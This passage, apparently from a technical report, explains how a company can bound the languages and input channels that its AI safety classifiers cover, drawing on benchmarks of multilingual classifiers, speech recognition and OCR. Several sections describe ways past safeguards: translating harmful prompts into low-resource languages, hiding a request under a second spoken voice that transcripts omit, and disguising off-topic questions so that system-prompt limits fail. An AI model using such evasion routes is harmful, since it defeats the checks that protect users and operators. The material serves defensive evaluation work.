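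Training carried over less well between groups. On six South Asian languages, a classifier trained on Chinese scored 82.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 86.3. The gap was eight points on HarmBench, one of the six test sets. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the gap was smaller, with the Hindi-trained classifier scoring 85.1 and the Chinese-trained one 85.8. In both groups, a classifier trained on both languages scored higher than one trained on either alone.

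Some languages did badly despite having a well-resourced relative in their group. The smaller version of CREST, the only one with public weights, averaged 83.7 in English but 77.7 in Thai, 78.5 in Icelandic and 79.1 in Hausa. Its lowest individual score was 62.4, for Thai on a set of harmful and harmless requests. Bansal and Mishra attribute the Icelandic result to complex word forms, which XLM-R splits into many small pieces.

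CREST's non-English training data and the non-English versions of all six test sets are machine translations. A classifier trained on translations may perform better on translated text than on text by native speakers. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected set with labels that reflect local norms, the larger version of CREST scored only 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this result illustrates the limits of translated data. CREST's scores therefore support a claim about translated requests in the languages tested, not about safety in 100 languages.

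### When the script itself triggers a warning

HaloGuard's developers first trained the classifier on English alone, and it missed translated harmful prompts much more often than English ones. They then translated the harmful examples into other languages but left the harmless ones in English, and the classifier made the opposite error, flagging harmless prompts in those languages.

Every Chinese sentence in the training data was now harmful, so the classifier learned to predict the label from the presence of Chinese characters alone. It gave a near-certain "unsafe" verdict to the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". This version would have scored excellently on a test containing only harmful prompts, because a classifier that flags everything in Chinese catches every harmful Chinese prompt.

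The developers included both harmful and harmless examples in each language. For each narrow type of harm, they had already written pairs of English prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that shared a topic and much of their vocabulary. They translated both prompts in each pair into 46 languages, so that neither the script nor the sensitive words would reveal the label. They also limited how many examples each language could contribute for each type of harm.

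Software checked the translations, with mixed success. A translation model once refused to translate a prompt, and its refusal, in Swahili, entered the data as a harmless example. The developers added a filter for such refusals. Another check used a language model to judge whether each translation kept the harmful intent of the original. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 accurate translations, so the developers turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. The training data for those three languages was therefore checked less, and the published results include no tests in any of them.

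*HaloGuard 1.0* reports these error rates for the finished classifiers, which have 0.8 and 4 billion parameters:

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged (0.8B) | Harmless prompts flagged (4B) | Harmful prompts missed (0.8B) | Harmful prompts missed (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
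| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |

The averages published with these results match the 17 languages in PolyGuard's test data, so the Indic row probably covers only Hindi and the Southeast Asian row only Thai.

The developers call their solution "only partial", in part because they compare these figures with an English false-alarm rate of 4.3% from other benchmarks. The result is better than they suggest when compared with English on the same test. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic are within two percentage points of English, so the classifier no longer treats every non-Latin script as a sign of danger. The remaining problem is severe but limited to two rows, where the classifier flags more than half of the harmless prompts.

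*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes its classifier's weaker performance in Indic and Southeast Asian languages to a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% of the English data. But the shares are even lower for the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group (25.4%) and the European and Semitic group (26.7%), where the classifier does much better, so the cause is still unclear.

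This affects the parcel company because it has declared Hindi in Devanagari. The test prompts include harmless requests designed to look suspicious, so the company's customers probably ask easier questions, and probably fewer than 68.5% of those would set off a false alarm. Still, the company could not rely on the 5.8% miss rate alone, because a classifier that blocks most Hindi messages will miss few harmful ones.

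### Chat ability is a poor substitute

Some newer classifiers take a written policy along with the message and reason about whether the message breaks it. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models of this kind with 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test of how well the models answer exam questions in 14 languages, but OpenAI states that this does not directly assess how well they classify content.

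Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, measured classification in ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. They started from questions by experts in six African countries, such as health workers, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it. The researchers translated the policies and conversations with Google Translate and discarded the translations that scored poorly. The table shows F1 scores for five classifiers:

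| Classifier | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |

Choosing between the two versions of the model by their scores on OpenAI's exam would have led to the wrong choice. The larger version scored higher in Swahili (72.7 to 63.5) and Yoruba (60.2 to 52.6), but it was worse at classifying conversations in African languages, and far worse when the policy was also in an African language. A company using either version should keep its policy in English, even when customers write in Swahili.

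CultureGuard's score of 67.0 is about what a classifier would get by flagging every conversation, if half of them break the policy, as the design intends. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard apply their own fixed categories of harm and cannot follow a new policy, which helps explain their low scores in English.

Results also varied among the African languages. When everything was translated, the models Abdullahi and colleagues examined misclassified an average of 24% of the Swahili conversations and 44% of the Nyanja ones. The Nyanja figure is based on only 39 conversations, and native speakers checked translations in just four languages, so some of the errors may come from the test rather than the models.

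### Bounding the claim

In its safety case, a company should count a classifier as a safeguard only in languages where someone has measured both its misses and its false alarms. In any other language, the company should assume that the classifier catches nothing. It can leave the classifier running there, but the company's claim about harmful requests then depends on the model's own refusals.

No published result covers the parcel company's full scope of English, Hindi, Swahili and English–Swahili mixtures. PolyGuard's developers did not train it on Swahili and report no separate Swahili score. CREST's developers tested it in all three languages, but used machine translations for Hindi and Swahili. HaloGuard was trained on all three, but has no Swahili result and blocks too much Hindi text.

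Prompts that mix languages need their own test, because a classifier that works well in each language separately can still fail on them. Kumar and colleagues found that PolyGuard's F1 score fell from 94.1 in English to 88.6 on one set of mixed-language prompts, while that of an older classifier, MD-Judge, fell from 91.2 to 50.0. HaloGuard's developers trained it only on examples that each use one language, and they say that it covers mixed-language prompts only partly.

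The company will therefore have to run its own tests, with perhaps 300 harmful and 300 harmless messages for each language and mixture, written or checked by speakers of those languages. If the classifier misses 30 of the harmful Swahili messages and flags 9 of the harmless ones, the 95% upper bounds on its miss and false alarm rates are about 13% and 5%. The company should choose the classifier's threshold before the test, because lowering it afterwards would reduce the misses and increase the false alarms.

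If the company translates messages into English before checking them, or checks transcripts of speech, it has to test the translation or transcription software together with the classifier. If a classifier that uses little compute decides which messages a more capable one will see, as in OpenAI's internal setup, the company has to test the two together, because the second can't catch a Swahili message that the first doesn't pass on.

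The company could then add this entry to its scope statement: "This entry covers only typed prompts. At threshold 0.5, classifier version 2.1 misses at most 13% of harmful Swahili requests of the kinds tested and flags at most 5% of harmless ones. We claim no credit for the classifier's performance on responses or on languages not listed."

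## Can images and speech be checked by converting them to text?

The parcel company's scope statement excludes images, speech and uploaded files, but customers want to send photographs of damaged parcels and leave voice messages. The easiest way to add these channels is to convert them to text, because the company already has a gate, a classifier and test results for text. Speech recognition software transcribes each voice message. Optical character recognition (OCR) extracts any text from a photograph, and a captioning model can describe the rest of the image. The gate and the classifier then process the result as if the customer had typed it.

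The company also has to decide whether the assistant receives only the transcript or the original recording. If it gets only the transcript, it works from the same words as the classifier, and the company's tests of typed requests remain relevant. If it gets the recording, conversation can be faster and more natural, but the assistant may respond to something the classifier never received.

A safety case that relies on converting images or speech to text assumes that the conversion preserves everything relevant to safety. The assumption fails when the software gets important words wrong or when the danger comes from something other than the words. A plain transcript omits tone of voice, the speaker's apparent age and most background sounds. OCR can lose the layout of a page, and it cannot capture a meaning that depends on a picture and its caption together.

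### OpenAI's voice tests in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4o model processes audio directly, but OpenAI checked it using transcripts. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI ran its existing moderation classifier on transcripts of the user's and the model's speech, and blocked the output if either contained harmful language. For most of its safety tests, OpenAI converted existing text prompts to speech with Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser, played them to the model and graded transcripts of the answers. The model scored 0.95 for avoiding unsafe answers to typed prompts and 0.93 for spoken ones. For avoiding needless refusals, it scored 0.81 and 0.82 respectively.

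Refusals therefore carried over well to clear, synthetic speech. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over one another. It also had anecdotal evidence that poor audio, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe. Safety behaviour did not vary across 27 human voices from many countries, but all the samples were in English. The external testers spoke a total of 45 languages, but that is not a test result for any of those languages.

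By July 2026, OpenAI was also using recordings of real users. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. For one set of tests, OpenAI took audio from users who had agreed to share it, removed personal details, transcribed the audio, generated the model's responses and evaluated them for safety. The card does not specify who or what graded the responses. It also does not specify whether the model received the recording or only the transcript, which would have left it unable to react to tone of voice.

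OpenAI created a second set by writing prompts based on its safety policies and turning them into synthesised speech. The table compares the larger model, GPT-Live-1, with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode (AVM). Higher scores are safer.

| Category | Real users: AVM | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: AVM | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
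| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The comparison favours the newer model, because OpenAI built the tests around cases and topics that its older models handled poorly. Even so, results on the two sets differ for emotional reliance, a user's unhealthy dependence on the assistant. GPT-Live-1 improved on the synthetic prompts but declined on the real ones, although the decline was not statistically significant. If OpenAI had tested only synthetic speech, it would have seen a clear improvement.

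OpenAI attributes such differences mainly to what people say. Real conversations are longer and more ambiguous than synthetic prompts, and some users keep pushing for an unsafe answer. Synthetic prompts can cover dangers that seldom appear in recordings, so a safety case needs both.

The sound of a synthetic voice may matter less, at least when the script stays the same. When Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people record some of the synthetic test scripts in *VoxSafeBench*, average scores changed by about three percentage points. But people reading a script do not hesitate or rephrase as customers do. Synthesis can also remove features of particular speakers. In *Beyond Manual Transcripts* (2025), software that detects Alzheimer's disease from speech was consistently less accurate on synthesised versions than on the original recordings.

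OpenAI does not say which languages it used in either set of GPT-Live tests. It mentions red teamers working "across languages" and links to a list of languages that ChatGPT supports. The parcel company could not use these scores as evidence about Swahili speech.

### How many spoken words survive

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

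S, D and I are the numbers of words that the software substitutes, drops and inserts, and N is the number of words the person said. The character error rate uses the same formula but counts letters instead of words.

Published error rates often come from people reading sentences aloud. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaSpeechBench*, instead transcribed spontaneous speech from YouTube by hand and ran leading recognisers on it. They also ran the systems on FLEURS, a standard collection of read speech. The table gives word error rates for the best system on each test, which was not always the same one, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe:

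| Language | Best system, read | Best system, spontaneous | GPT-4o Transcribe, read | GPT-4o Transcribe, spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 29.2% |
| Thai | 5.9% | 10.8% | 5.9% | 48.8% |
| Tagalog | 6.6% | 23.7% | 7.3% | 38.6% |
| Malay | 3.9% | 25.2% | 4.4% | 52.3% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 7.8% | 37.1% | 14.3% | 64.2% |

GPT-4o Transcribe had the lowest error rate of any system on read Thai but got almost half the words wrong in spontaneous Thai. A company that chose it from the read-speech results would have badly overestimated its accuracy on spontaneous speech. Voice messages to a parcel company are probably clearer than many YouTube videos, but they are also spontaneous.

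Error rates also differ between English accents. The lowest error rate of any recogniser tested was 7.0% for Indian English and 23.7% for Scottish English, though the recordings also differed in content. On Indian English, Microsoft's Azure recogniser had an error rate of 33.0% and Google's Chirp 3 had 8.1%. The parcel company therefore has to list accents in its scope and test the particular recogniser it will use.

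Few speech recognisers are usable for African languages. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 openly available models on 39 languages. The best had a median word error rate of 34% and a median character error rate of 9%. The word rate is higher partly because one wrong letter makes a whole word count as wrong, so a classifier may still recognise much of the text. The eleventh-best model had a character error rate of 20%, but the twelfth had 46%. Swahili was among the easier languages, but the published averages for each language include all 52 models, 19 of them trained only on English, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of the recogniser a company would choose.

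Developers again advertise more languages than their models transcribe reliably. The model family that led this comparison, described in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), covers more than 1,600 languages. For each of 549 of these languages, the developers had less than ten hours of training speech, and the models met the developers' quality threshold in only about a third of the 549.

A word error rate does not show whether the harmful part of a message was transcribed correctly. If errors affected each word independently at the best rate for spontaneous Tagalog, a six-word harmful phrase would be transcribed correctly only about one time in five. A classifier can often cope with one wrong word, but errors can be concentrated in the words that matter. *From Sound to Sense* (2026) describes systems that find an object in a satellite image from a spoken description. A weak recogniser tended to mistranscribe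 words such as "upper-left", which distinguish one object from another. Accuracy was 53.0% with its transcripts, 80.8% with those of a better recogniser and 81.0% with the exact text. So conversion can preserve almost all of the accuracy when the recogniser is good and the words contain all the relevant information.

Recognition errors can also let out-of-scope speech through the gate. *LoASR-Bench* (2026), a test of speech models in 25 languages, found that the models often confused scripts and misidentified languages. If a recogniser mistakes Tagalog for English and writes English words, a gate that checks the transcript will find nothing out of scope. The company should identify the language from the recording before transcribing it.

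### Writing in pictures

OCR depends heavily on the script. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026), in *GlotOCR Bench*, turned sentences in 158 scripts into clean and artificially aged images and asked 14 models to transcribe them. They counted a transcription as accurate if no more than 5% of its characters were wrong. The table shows the share of sentences that three of the models transcribed accurately:

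| Model | Latin | Nine mid-tier scripts | Other 148 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3% | 82.7% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5% | 67.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 1.6% |

The middle group includes Arabic, Cyrillic, Thai and Devanagari. The last group includes many historical scripts, which lower its average, but also Khmer, Sinhala and Ethiopic, which tens of millions of people use. Newer models may read more scripts, but the images contained computer fonts, so the results do not cover handwriting or a creased label photographed at an angle.

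For a safety check, how the models fail is a bigger problem than how often they fail. When they cannot read a script, they tend to produce fluent-looking text in a similar script they can read, instead of signalling the failure. Kargaran and colleagues give the example of Gujarati writing that comes out in Devanagari. The parcel company has declared Hindi in Devanagari and excluded Gujarati, so a gate that checks the script after OCR could pass a Gujarati image as Hindi. The classifier would then assess words that the customer never wrote.

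### Risks outside the words

Even a perfect transcript can lead to the wrong decision. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) presents 183 scenarios in which a caller's words stay the same but the sound changes, and in nearly all of them the correct action changes too. In one, a medical monitor beeps in the background as a customer agrees to have their electricity cut off. British rules require the company to protect such a customer.

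Mangla gave 23 systems both the recordings and the exact transcripts. When working from transcripts, the systems carried out the routine request on 54% of the calls where the sound showed that a protective response was needed. When they worked from recordings, that rate was only 12 percentage points lower. All four leading systems could identify the monitor when Mangla asked about it directly, yet three scheduled the disconnection. The exact rates are uncertain because most of the audio was synthetic and an AI model approved many clips that no person had rated.

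Wang and colleagues found the same weakness with children's voices. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio simply answered every request in that test, including a child's question about how to use a power drill. Gemini-3-Pro took the child's voice into account in 39.5% of cases. Text models responded appropriately in 92.5% of cases when the researchers added "The speaker is a child" to the written request.

A transcript that also describes the voice might work better than giving the model the recording. In Mangla's test on emotional calls, a text-only model given a written description of the voice acted correctly 76% of the time, while no system working from the recording alone exceeded 57%. But Mangla took the descriptions from the instructions used to synthesise the speech, so they were always right. A real transcriber that added tags for emotions and sounds improved the results only slightly.

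An attacker can exploit the difference between a recording and its transcript. Wang and colleagues hid a harmful request behind a harmless one spoken at the same time. They then took the hidden requests that had drawn unsafe answers and played them alone. For every model, at least 46.8% of those requests then got a safe response. In Mangla's tests, transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, omitted 35 of 36 second voices. If the parcel company's assistant receives the recording, it could follow an instruction that the transcript omits. The company should therefore check the assistant's answers as well as the customer's words.

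Pictures raise a similar problem when a caption changes their meaning. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) compares classifiers on Hateful Memes, a collection where the harm often depends on the picture and text together. The best classifier that used only the picture or only the text had an F1 score of 0.53, and a model that used both scored 0.80. On Arabic memes, the scores were 0.51 and 0.61. The model that used both was also a more elaborate reasoning system, which may explain part of the gap.

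OCR alone cannot close that gap, but a detailed description might. *Read as You See* (Pan, 2025) used a small vision model to describe each meme in words and a text-only model to judge the description. This method performed about as well as more resource-intensive systems on seven datasets. The company could use it for photographs, but would have to test the descriptions' accuracy for each script and kind of picture it accepts.

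### Multiplying the failures

Suppose the conversion preserves the harmful content of a message 90% of the time, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful content it receives. If the classifier catches nothing when conversion fails, the chain catches:

0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

14.5% of harmful messages get past the classifier, almost three times the 5% expected from the classifier's test alone. A perfect classifier would raise the share caught from 85.5% to only 90%, while a perfect converter would raise it to 95%, so the company should improve the converter first.

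A damaged transcript may still contain enough to trigger the classifier. If *c* is the share of messages that convert successfully, *k* is the classifier's catch rate on those and *r* is its catch rate on the rest, then:

share caught = ck + (1 − c)r

With *r* at 50%, the total is 90.5%. Unless the company has measured *r*, it should assume zero.

The rates also vary by language. Suppose, using invented figures, that conversion preserves the harmful content in 97% of harmful English messages and 75% of harmful Swahili ones, and that the classifier catches 95% of the preserved English cases and 90% of the preserved Swahili ones. Together, the two steps catch about 92% of harmful English messages and 67.5% of harmful Swahili ones. Translating the Swahili transcripts into English would add another conversion, which would also lose some content.

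The company can't take *k* from a test on clean typed text, because transcripts have missing punctuation and misheard words. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) converted their classifier's training text to speech and back to text so that the classifier would learn from typical transcription errors. On one set of spoken tests, this raised its accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6%.

The safest approach is to test transcription and the text check together, using recordings. If 44 of 300 harmful Swahili recordings get through, the observed miss rate is 14.7% and the 95% upper bound is between 18% and 19%. The company also needs to test harmless recordings, because a transcription error can make a harmless message look dangerous.

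### Classifiers that read images or audio directly

A company can avoid conversion by using a classifier that takes the image or recording directly. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia classifier that judges a single image together with text. Its average F1 score on two sets of image-and-text requests was 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the best alternative tested. On text alone it scored 0.85, slightly below Qwen3Guard's 0.89.

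Nvidia trained the classifier on 12 languages, but tested it on multilingual text and on images separately. Neither set of tests shows how it judges Hindi writing inside a photograph. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes another such classifier, also evaluates image safety and multilingual classification separately. Tests can therefore be accurately described as "multilingual and multimodal" even if none of them combines multiple languages with images.

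Singh and colleagues' classifier does not accept audio, video or multi-page documents. Most of its false alarms come from forms, scanned pages and charts, partly because these can resemble private information. A parcel company receives many photographs of labels with names and addresses, so it should test the classifier on those before relying on it.

For sound, Kang and colleagues combined both approaches. One part of their system transcribes speech with Whisper and classifies the text. The other analyses the recording for features such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or gunfire. Written rules then combine the results, for example to block sexual content in a child's voice. On their spoken test set, the text part judged the words correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Gemini 3 working from the audio. Their audio classifier judged the voice itself correctly 83.2% of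 the time, compared with 35.7% for Gemini 3.

The first comparison suggests that a transcript is good enough for judging words, at least in English. The second probably overstates the advantage of a dedicated audio classifier, because systems had to name celebrities from their voices. Developers may train general models to refuse this, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Kang and colleagues also built the test set themselves, largely from synthetic speech. They trained their text classifier only on English. Its F1 score was 0.862 in English and 0.562 in Hindi, and they did not test Swahili.

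Classifying speech directly, without transcribing it first, may work better for people who speak a dialect. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) compares ways of identifying the topic or purpose of German sentences. Text models worked best on standard German, while speech models tended to do better on dialect. The parcel company could run a speech classifier alongside the transcript check, and it would have to test both in every language and accent it declares.

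### The scope of a converted channel

A converted channel can cover at most the languages in which the company has tested both the converter and the classifier. Suppose it has tested its speech recogniser on English, Swahili and Tagalog, and its classifier on English, Swahili and Hindi text. The voice channel can then cover at most English and Swahili, because the company has no evidence that the recogniser transcribes Hindi speech accurately or that the classifier can correctly classify Tagalog transcripts.

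Even that overlap is an upper limit, because the recogniser may have passed its tests with only one accent, and the classifier with only clean typed text. For images, the company has to compare scripts as well as languages, since OCR that reads Hindi in Devanagari may fail on another language's script.

After testing the whole chain, the company could replace "speech excluded" in its scope statement with an entry such as: "The claim covers harmful requests expressed in words in voice messages from one speaker at a time, transcribed by recogniser version 4. The messages may be in English with British, Indian or Kenyan accents, or in Swahili with Kenyan accents. The claim does not cover risks that depend on tone, the speaker's age, background sounds or a second voice."

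## What should a system do with inputs outside its scope?

The last line of the parcel company's scope statement puts everything it doesn't list outside the declared scope, but doesn't specify how to handle those inputs. When the gate flags a Tagalog message, the assistant still has to reply. The company can have it decline, ask the customer to switch language, translate the message, answer with restrictions, answer with a warning, or pass the conversation to a person. Each fallback has its own failure modes and needs its own evidence.

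### Declining, or asking the customer to switch

The gate declines a message by stopping it before it reaches the model and sending a fixed reply. A Tagalog speaker, for example, has to check the Tagalog version only once, so the company can prepare the reply in far more languages than it could test the model in. The company needs evidence that speakers understand each version and that the software picks the right one. Picking the right version is harder than deciding whether to decline, because the identifier has to name the excluded language, not just recognise that it is excluded.

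NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to products built on language models, has ready-made refusals in nine languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Thai, according to NVIDIA's *Content Safety*. If the detected language isn't one of the nine, the toolkit sends the English refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." If the parcel company reused these texts for its gate, Tagalog speakers would get a refusal that some of them couldn't read. Those who could read it wouldn't learn why they were refused or where else to go. A better text would name the languages the assistant handles and give another way to reach the company. When the identifier can't clearly determine the language, the text could appear in several likely ones.

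Asking customers to switch to a declared language works for those who know one, and it lets customers whom the gate blocked by mistake carry on. The company needs to know how many customers can switch and how well the assistant handles their English, which may differ from the English in its tests, especially as some will paste in text from a translation website. Switching channel is often easier than switching language. A customer who uploads a photograph of a crushed box can usually describe it in text, though someone who sent a voice message because they struggle to write cannot switch to typing.

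### Translating first

In the full version of this fallback, software identifies the language and translates the message into English. The classifier checks the English text, the assistant answers it, and the software translates the answer back. A cheaper version translates the message only for the classifier and gives the assistant the original. But the assistant then works in an untested language, so the company's tests on English requests don't apply to its answers.

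Translation can hide the content a classifier is meant to detect. Kumar and colleagues warn that mistranslations and invented content can change how toxic or risky a text is. When Bansal and Mishra translated CREST's training data out of English, they instructed some translation models to avoid "over-cleansing", which could make a sentence seem less harmful. The same softening in translation into English would make a threat look like a complaint.

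Better translation software would not remove every error. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 12 translated prompts, and the speakers found that five were translated perfectly but their framing had shifted. The requests seemed less threatening or less specific in the speaker's culture, or the level of formality had changed.

To support this fallback with evidence, the company has to test the whole chain in each language, as it would for transcribed speech. Once it has that evidence for Tagalog, it can add translated Tagalog to its declared scope, and translation is no longer a fallback. Until then, it should use translation only to increase caution. It has good reason to block a message or alert someone if the translation contains a threat, but it shouldn't relax its precautions because a translation looks harmless.

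### Answering with restrictions or a warning

The company could let the assistant answer in Tagalog but switch off its tools for actions that are hard to undo, such as redirecting a parcel or issuing a refund. The assistant could still look up a tracking number. The evidence for the safety case would be a list of the remaining tools and the worst that each could do. Even without tools, though, the assistant could explain in Tagalog how to steal a parcel. To prevent that, the company would have to limit replies to prewritten sentences with details such as the delivery date filled in.

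Stricter classifier thresholds help only if harmful Tagalog messages score higher than harmless ones. Suppose the classifier performs poorly in Tagalog and gives a typical harmful message a score of 0.1. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would then catch almost no additional harmful messages. A classifier can also flag most harmless messages, as HaloGuard's did in Hindi and Thai. The company can't tell which problem it has without labelled Tagalog messages, and with those it could test the classifier properly.

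A warning, such as "I may make mistakes in this language", leaves the answer unchanged. It may prompt an honest customer to check a delivery date, but it does nothing to stop a hostile customer. Even for honest customers, the company would need evidence that they read the warning and check. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets rules for how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to ISIS. A model that writes the pamphlet breaks the rules even if it adds a disclaimer.

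Safeguards can fail much more often in languages outside a system's scope. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. The gap is much smaller in recent frontier models, but a deployer can't know its size in their own product without testing.

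Some moderation services give the warning to the developer instead of the user. Microsoft's *Language support* lists eight languages in which Microsoft specifically trained and tested most of its Azure AI Content Safety models. It adds that the models can work in many others, with varying quality, and tells developers to run their own tests. Developers don't have to specify a language for text moderation, so a company could send text in Tagalog, which isn't one of the eight, and take a low risk score to mean the text is safe. An "unsupported language" error would be safer, because the company's software would then have to handle the text another way.

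### Passing the message to a person

Handing the message to a person is the most flexible fallback, because a person can ask what the customer meant, but it is also the most expensive. In the earlier example of a million messages a day, the gate blocked 47,400. At five minutes each, these would take 3,950 hours, or about 494 employees working eight-hour days. If the assistant first asked customers which language they were using, and every customer blocked by mistake corrected the error, 18,000 messages would remain, which would still need about 188 employees.

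The company needs evidence about which languages its staff can read at each hour, how long customers wait, and how many give up. If nobody on duty reads Tagalog, the employee will use translation software and be subject to its errors, though a person is more likely to notice when a sentence makes no sense. If the assistant promises a person who never arrives, the customer may be worse off than if it had clearly refused.

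### Can the model enforce the limit itself?

The easiest way to set up any of these fallbacks is to describe it in the system prompt, for example by telling the model to answer only in the declared languages and otherwise send a fixed text. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models obey a similar instruction about topics in *OffTopicEval*. They gave 20 open-weight models system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't handle and gave a fallback response.

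The researchers then asked three kinds of question:

- questions within the assistant's purpose, which GPT-5 wrote and three people checked;
- 3,351 plainly off-topic exam questions;
- the same exam questions after another model had disguised them to resemble the assistant's usual work.

They called the result operational safety and calculated it as:

OS = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A is the share of on-topic questions the model accepts. R is the average of its refusal rates on the plain and the disguised off-topic questions. This formula, the harmonic mean, gives a low score to a model that does badly on either part. The English results include:

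| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 79.96% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.77% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.33% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.93% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.84% |

Mistral has the highest score in the main comparison, but it refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. The range from 23.84% to 79.96% leaves out some versions of Qwen-3, which scored from 3.80% to 88.64%. Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 97%, while GPT-5 refused only 63% of the disguised questions. All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

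Lei and colleagues added a sentence after the user's question telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. This raised Llama-3.3's score by 41 percentage points, to 95%, but lowered Gemma-3 (27B)'s score by 13 points because the model began to refuse most on-topic questions. An alternative instruction, to restate the question in its simplest form before answering, raised Llama-3.3's score by 23 points and lowered Gemma-3's by 6.

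*OffTopicEval* tests topic limits, so it is only indirect evidence about language limits. A message wholly in Tagalog may be easier to recognise as out of scope than a chemistry question disguised as a bank query. But the paper also reports results in Chinese and Hindi, and one of them shows that a fallback tuned in English can fail in another language. Adding the sentence about focusing on the system prompt raised Mistral's score from 81% to 89% in English but cut it from 79% to 31% in Hindi, where the model accepted only 19% of on-topic questions. The parcel company has declared Hindi, so it would have to test any such instruction in Hindi too.

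Refusals also weakened within a conversation. Acting as an assistant that answers staff questions, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered one disguised question. A company that relies on the model to enforce a limit therefore has to test whole conversations.

### A separate admission step

The alternative is to make the decision outside the model. *SafeShield* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system for small language models that decides whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to answer, and whether to release the answer. The system records each decision, whether an approval or a rejection, along with the rule behind it, the information used and the outcome.

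To test whether the decision itself mattered, the researchers ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts twice. In one run, a rejection stopped the request. In the other, the system recorded the same rejection but let the request continue. Without enforcement, the share of harmful requests intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, while the share of harmless requests refused barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.5%. The model's own refusals and the later checks accounted for the remaining interceptions. Marking Tagalog messages as "out of scope" in a log therefore adds no protection unless the system also stops or redirects them.

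The researchers designed the admission step for harmful requests and prompt attacks, but the parcel company could use the same structure for language. Each record would contain the language identifier's version, the languages it rated most probable, the threshold and the fallback the customer received. A reviewer could then count how often each fallback occurred and read a sample of the records.

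### When the system prompt fixes a language

A model may not interpret an instruction such as "respond only in English" as a limit on scope. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives the example of an operator, the business deploying the model, who writes "Respond only in formal English and do not use casual language", and a user who then writes in French. The operator may have wanted English whatever the user's language, or may have cared only about formality and not thought of French speakers. Claude should look for clues in the rest of the prompt and, if there are none, might answer formally in both English and French.

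That is a sensible compromise for the user, but it would produce French text that a company with an English-only scope had never tested. Anthropic lets operators stop users from changing the reply language. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary, advises operators to make this restriction explicit by adding "even if users request or talk in a different language".

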